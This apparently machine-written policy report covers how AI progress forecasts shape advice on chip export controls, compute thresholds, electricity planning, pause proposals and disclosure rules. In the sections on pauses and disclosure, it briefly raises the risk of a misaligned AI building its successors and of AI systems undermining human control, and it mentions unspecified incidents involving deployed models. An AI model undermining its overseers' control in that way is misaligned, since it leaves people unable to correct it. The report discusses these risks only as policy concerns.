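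The two sides may be getting closer. In spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030. The median year for artificial general intelligence was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Superforecasters had been the more skeptical group in 2022, but in these forecasts they expected slightly faster progress than the experts.

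Neither side has a track record yet on the long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views about risks by 2100. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

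## How the estimates enter policy advice

Policy advice requires more than an estimate. Someone who cites China's small share of the world's AI chips to argue for strict export controls also needs to explain what caused the gap, argue that it is worth keeping, and give a reason to think the proposed rule would keep it. These additional steps are usually less certain than the estimate, but critics often attack the estimate because it has a number attached.

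| Step | Example: chip export controls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | About 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China | The figure may miss smuggled or rented chips |
| Claim about causes | Export controls keep the share low | Lower spending may explain much of the gap |
| Value judgment | Slower AI progress in China is worth the lost sales and added tension | People who accept the first two steps may disagree |
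| Proposed action | Refuse licenses for better chips | Buyers may rent chips abroad, or China may build its own sooner |

An estimate can also lose its qualifications before it reaches a policymaker. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is an example. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary omits METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times and the restriction to well-specified tasks. It also compares the current pace with that of a year ago, whereas METR's baseline was an average over the 19 months to October 2025.

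### Where the chips went

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI calculates these shares from customs records and counts the chips China makes itself. If the same shares applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.4 million and China about 2 million.

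An older dataset gives a smaller gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, or five to one, but its dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

Smuggling probably doesn't change the comparison much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate by researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That is about 5% of China's estimated 2 million. Several years of smuggling at that rate would still leave a large gap.

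Renting could matter more, because a Chinese company can use chips in another country over the internet. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay from May 2026, points out that no rule capped how much compute a Chinese customer could rent, even on Nvidia's newest chips. Cloud companies don't publish how much Chinese customers rent. If Chinese companies rented 5% of the chips in the United States, they would gain about 720,000 H100-equivalents and have over a third more compute than the import figures suggest.

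Epoch AI also reported in November that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power. It now puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW, which lowers the computing ratio to about 5.5%.

This 18-fold gap arises because Colossus 2 has about 7.3 times as much power and gets about 2.5 times as much computation from each watt. Export controls most directly affect the gap in computation per watt, because they keep Huawei from using the best chips and factories. They may also contribute to the gap in power, if Huawei has too few chips to fill a larger site.

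Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers, but the ratio between the two sites is about twice the ratio between the two countries. An advocate who applied the 7% figure to China as a whole would therefore make the country look much further behind than it is. The site comparison is more relevant to whether China could run a very large training job at a single site. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion may have 3.7 million.

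### How much of the gap export controls explain

China might have had fewer chips than the United States even without export controls. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion, wrote that American companies were investing 4 to 5 times as much as Chinese ones. If both paid the same prices, that difference in spending would give the United States 4 to 5 times as much compute. Export controls and everything else would then account for only the remaining factor of 1.4 to 1.8 of the gap. But Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, so this calculation could understate the effect of the controls.

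Software is another cause. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. China's government has also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States allowed.

The strongest evidence that export controls matter concerns high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Foreign companies make most of it, and the United States restricts its sale to China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computation per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 advantages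 implies that Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would reach only about 11%.

### The same figures, opposite advice

Supporters of export controls conclude that the United States should keep an advantage China can't quickly overcome. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. China could then build some of the world's largest data centers, and its developers could narrow the gap with the leading American models.

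Opponents fear that export controls will create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips will get used to Chinese ones and write software for them. Nvidia might then find few customers in China even if the United States lifted the controls.

Either side can make the three million chips sound large or small by choosing what to compare them with. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the sale would more than double China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. But it would be 9% of the 33 million H100-equivalents that companies would sell worldwide in 2026 if sales kept growing at their recent rate.

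Much of the disagreement is about timing. If memory supply limits Huawei's output until 2028, more demand for its chips can't increase that output much before then. This favors the supporters in the short run, but the opponents' argument gets stronger over a decade. The LessWrong commenter thought that China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when it might have mastered the most advanced chip-making machines and American companies might be short of electricity.

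The advice therefore depends on when AI becomes strategically decisive. Someone who expects AI to replace top researchers in 2027 has good reason to value a lead that lasts until 2029, even if securing it speeds up China's chip industry, while someone who expects this in 2040 should worry more about that industry. Advocates rarely state which date they are assuming, although it may affect their conclusion more than any chip count.

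Policymakers also have to decide how valuable a lead over China is, which they can't do from chip counts alone. A smaller Chinese AI industry might lower military risks, but it would also reduce American companies' sales, give Chinese patients and students worse tools, and perhaps make an agreement on AI safety harder to reach.

### The American rules

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell H200s to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule caps a chip's sales to China at half its American sales and requires testing in the United States before export. The government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips. Sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China remained barred.

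The January rule was a compromise between the two positions, since it let China buy older chips while American buyers kept the newest. But a Chinese company that couldn't buy a Blackwell chip could still rent one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends a "know your customer" scheme, in which suppliers would have to check who is using their compute. This would help enforce the controls, as their supporters want, and produce the rental figures that both sides lack.

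The government has also applied export controls to AI models. In June 2026 The Washington Post reported that members of Congress from both parties wanted to know what analysis, if any, officials had done before restricting Anthropic's models, and whether those models could do anything that other companies' models couldn't. In the debate over chip controls, by contrast, people argue over published estimates.

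### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

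Regulators based thresholds on compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Compute also roughly tracks capability and is hard to fake. A compute threshold spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. At 40% utilization, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

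To forecast how many models will exceed a compute threshold, analysts start with the distribution of training compute across existing models, then project how total compute will grow and how developers will divide it. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 50 times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, a developer nearly two and a half years behind the leader would still exceed that threshold.

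Regulators could instead use a moving threshold. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so a company might not know whether the rule covered its model. The rule could also stop covering a model because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was no safer than before.

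Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they allow models below the threshold to be as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind. The EU settled on its threshold in December 2023. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, developers can now get the same capability from about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and if they have improved tenfold a year, from about 10^22. Lowering the threshold to match even the slower rate would cover training runs that cost about half a million dollars, and therefore many universities and small companies.

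Inference weakens the threshold further, because a developer can train a model below it and then let the model use much more compute for each answer. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this extra compute on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed threshold to work well.

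The usual reply is that the threshold only needs to identify models worth a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this argument and recommends that regulators base the strictest requirements on tests of what a model can do. The EU's law partly follows this approach. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous, and the Commission can add models below it or change the threshold as algorithms improve. The law is therefore less rigid than its critics sometimes suggest, but it will miss dangerous small models unless somebody tests them.

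### Planning for power

Electricity planners use similar forecasts and have to act on them years before finding out whether the forecasts were right. The Federation of American Scientists cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute that data centers will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%. If total use is about 4,500 terawatt-hours a year, the ends of that range differ by about 40 gigawatts of continuous supply, roughly the output of 40 large nuclear reactors.

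If utilities build for the high end and demand stays low, other customers may have to pay for unused plants and power lines. If they build for the low end and demand is high, prices may rise or data centers may have to wait. National trends don't help much in choosing where to build, since a developer can cancel or shrink any one site. Financing adds to this risk. In June Epoch AI found that investment by the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, which would make their plans more dependent on lenders.

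A utility can also protect itself against a wrong forecast. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Developers then lose money if they exaggerate their needs, and households bear less of the cost if the boom ends.

### How the International AI Safety Report words it

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, but it makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

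The 2026 edition's summary describes three "plausible" paths for AI progress to 2030 but gives no probabilities for them. Progress could slow or stop because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The summary is also cautious about compute, stating that developers "are betting" that it will remain important and have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers.

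This wording helps writers who disagree, and advisers from many countries, accept one text. But it is less useful to a minister with a limited budget, who would prepare differently for a 5% chance of dramatic acceleration than for a 50% chance. The report could have published the range of its writers' probabilities and still stayed neutral on policy.

An annual report also dates quickly. The February 2026 edition reports that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do 3.1-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The tests may differ, but a government that relied on the February figure in the summer would have badly underestimated the best model.

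### Calls for a pause

The AI Futures Project gives the most direct example of advice based on an acceleration estimate. Lifland and colleagues argue that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI. The group would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

They give two reasons besides the date. First, they think companies are not on track to align such a system (make it reliably pursue what its developers intend), and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Second, they think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. METR's data on Anthropic's pace don't establish either claim. A reader could accept the 2027 forecast and still reject the pause because alignment looks manageable, or because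 a pause might help whichever developer ignored it.

METR itself drew a milder conclusion, judging that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. The two positions are compatible, because METR assessed existing models and the AI Futures Project is worried about later ones. But METR's estimate doesn't by itself imply a pause.

The project already favored an agreement before METR's report appeared, so METR's estimate made the proposal more urgent but wasn't the original reason for it. In July the project published *Plan A*, which *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes as an arms-control deal between the United States and China. Both countries would regulate advanced AI together, and nearly everything an AI researcher could see, including code and experimental results, would be open to everyone. If one side objected to a line of research, the two countries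 could agree to ban it.

An agreement would need verification, and existing measurements could provide only part of it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one of several verification methods. Inspectors could use them to detect a large undeclared data center, but not to tell whether a known one was being used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions. Final training runs also seem to use a small part of developers' compute, so a company could hide one among permitted experiments. Inspectors would probably need access to the companies' own records.

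### Calls for disclosure

Other proposals would give the public or Congress more evidence before anyone decides on a pause. In March 2025 METR advised the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. It also suggested preparing rules requiring developers to report training runs above a certain size. METR has since published a proposal to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

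Writing in a personal capacity rather than for METR, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that private inspections may not be enough. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the numbers mean. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, so outsiders can't check an inspector's judgment that the risk is low. If companies published the evidence, other researchers could challenge it and gradually develop standards.

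The journalist Kelsey Piper wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Congress could then see METR's full report, including what Anthropic redacted, and ask what else the company knows. Someone can support a subpoena without accepting that progress has doubled, because the undisclosed evidence is more informative when the public estimate is less certain.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not given them information they had requested about incidents involving its models. They asked the company to publish METR's findings on those incidents in full.

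There are good arguments against a subpoena. Leaks could help competitors, although a committee can review documents in private. Much of the redacted evidence is also ambiguous, so lawmakers might learn less than they hope. And if Congress subpoenaed only Anthropic, the company that let METR in, other developers might decide never to invite an inspector. Demanding the same information from every leading developer would avoid that problem and show whether Anthropic is unusual.

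The source of a warning can also affect how lawmakers receive it. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organizations that warn about AI's harms. Such funding is another reason to publish data that people with different interests can check, though it doesn't make an estimate wrong.

### Whether to act on uncertain models

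One argument against acting on these forecasts is their record. The AI Futures Project's own model largely missed the recent acceleration, and the new forecast relies heavily on one redacted assessment of one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They acknowledged that their modeling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusions. Another argument is that a pause would certainly delay useful medicines and software, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never come. A false alarm could also make people ignore the next warning.

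Those who favor acting on the forecasts reply that waiting also has consequences. Teige (2026), in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control*, argues that demanding certainty about the date and form of a catastrophe sets an impossible standard of proof. Laws also take time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its requirements for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, a government that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts legislating will be years late.

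A simple rule helps to show what the two sides disagree about. A government should act if

probability that the forecast is right > cost of acting / harm prevented if it is right

An estimate of the harm a policy would prevent has to allow for the chance that advanced AI would turn out well anyway and the chance that the policy would fail. Suppose a pause would do 1 unit of harm, and would prevent 10 units of expected harm if advanced AI were about to arrive. The pause is then worthwhile if the probability of that arrival is above 10%. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% for AI better than top experts before 2028 and Ege Erdil's 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 would both justify it. If the pause would prevent only 2 units, the probability has to exceed 50%, and most of these forecasts would not justify it.

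So whether people agree on the date does not determine whether they agree about a pause. More precise forecasts help only when the probability is near the break-even point, above which a policy is worth adopting. That point is low for measures with few downsides, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does. The uncertainty of the models is therefore a much better argument against a long pause than against a reporting requirement.

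Governments could also pass a rule now that takes effect only when a measurement crosses a set threshold. The dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold shows how hard such a rule is to write. Before anyone knew the result, the law would have to specify the measure, the baseline and who decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

### Influence and citation

It is easy to find officials who use these estimates, but much harder to show that an estimate changed a decision. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart computing capacity by country, and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, but this doesn't show that it affected any policy.

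Dates can rule out some claims of influence. Epoch AI published its chip import figures in October 2026, so they can't have shaped the January rule on H200s. Governments also often don't adopt the formal advice they receive. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan didn't include the reporting requirement for large training runs that METR had suggested in March.

The evidence that forecasters take part in making policy is stronger. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought were in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate in September 2026, but it concerned incidents with AI agents rather than the pace of research.

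Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, but they did so after a series of incidents, so the slowdowns don't clearly count as influence by forecasters either. An official decision that cites an estimate as its reason would be stronger evidence. The EU's threshold could provide a test, because the AI Act directs the Commission to adjust it when algorithms or hardware improve. If the Commission does so, its explanation should show whose figures it used.
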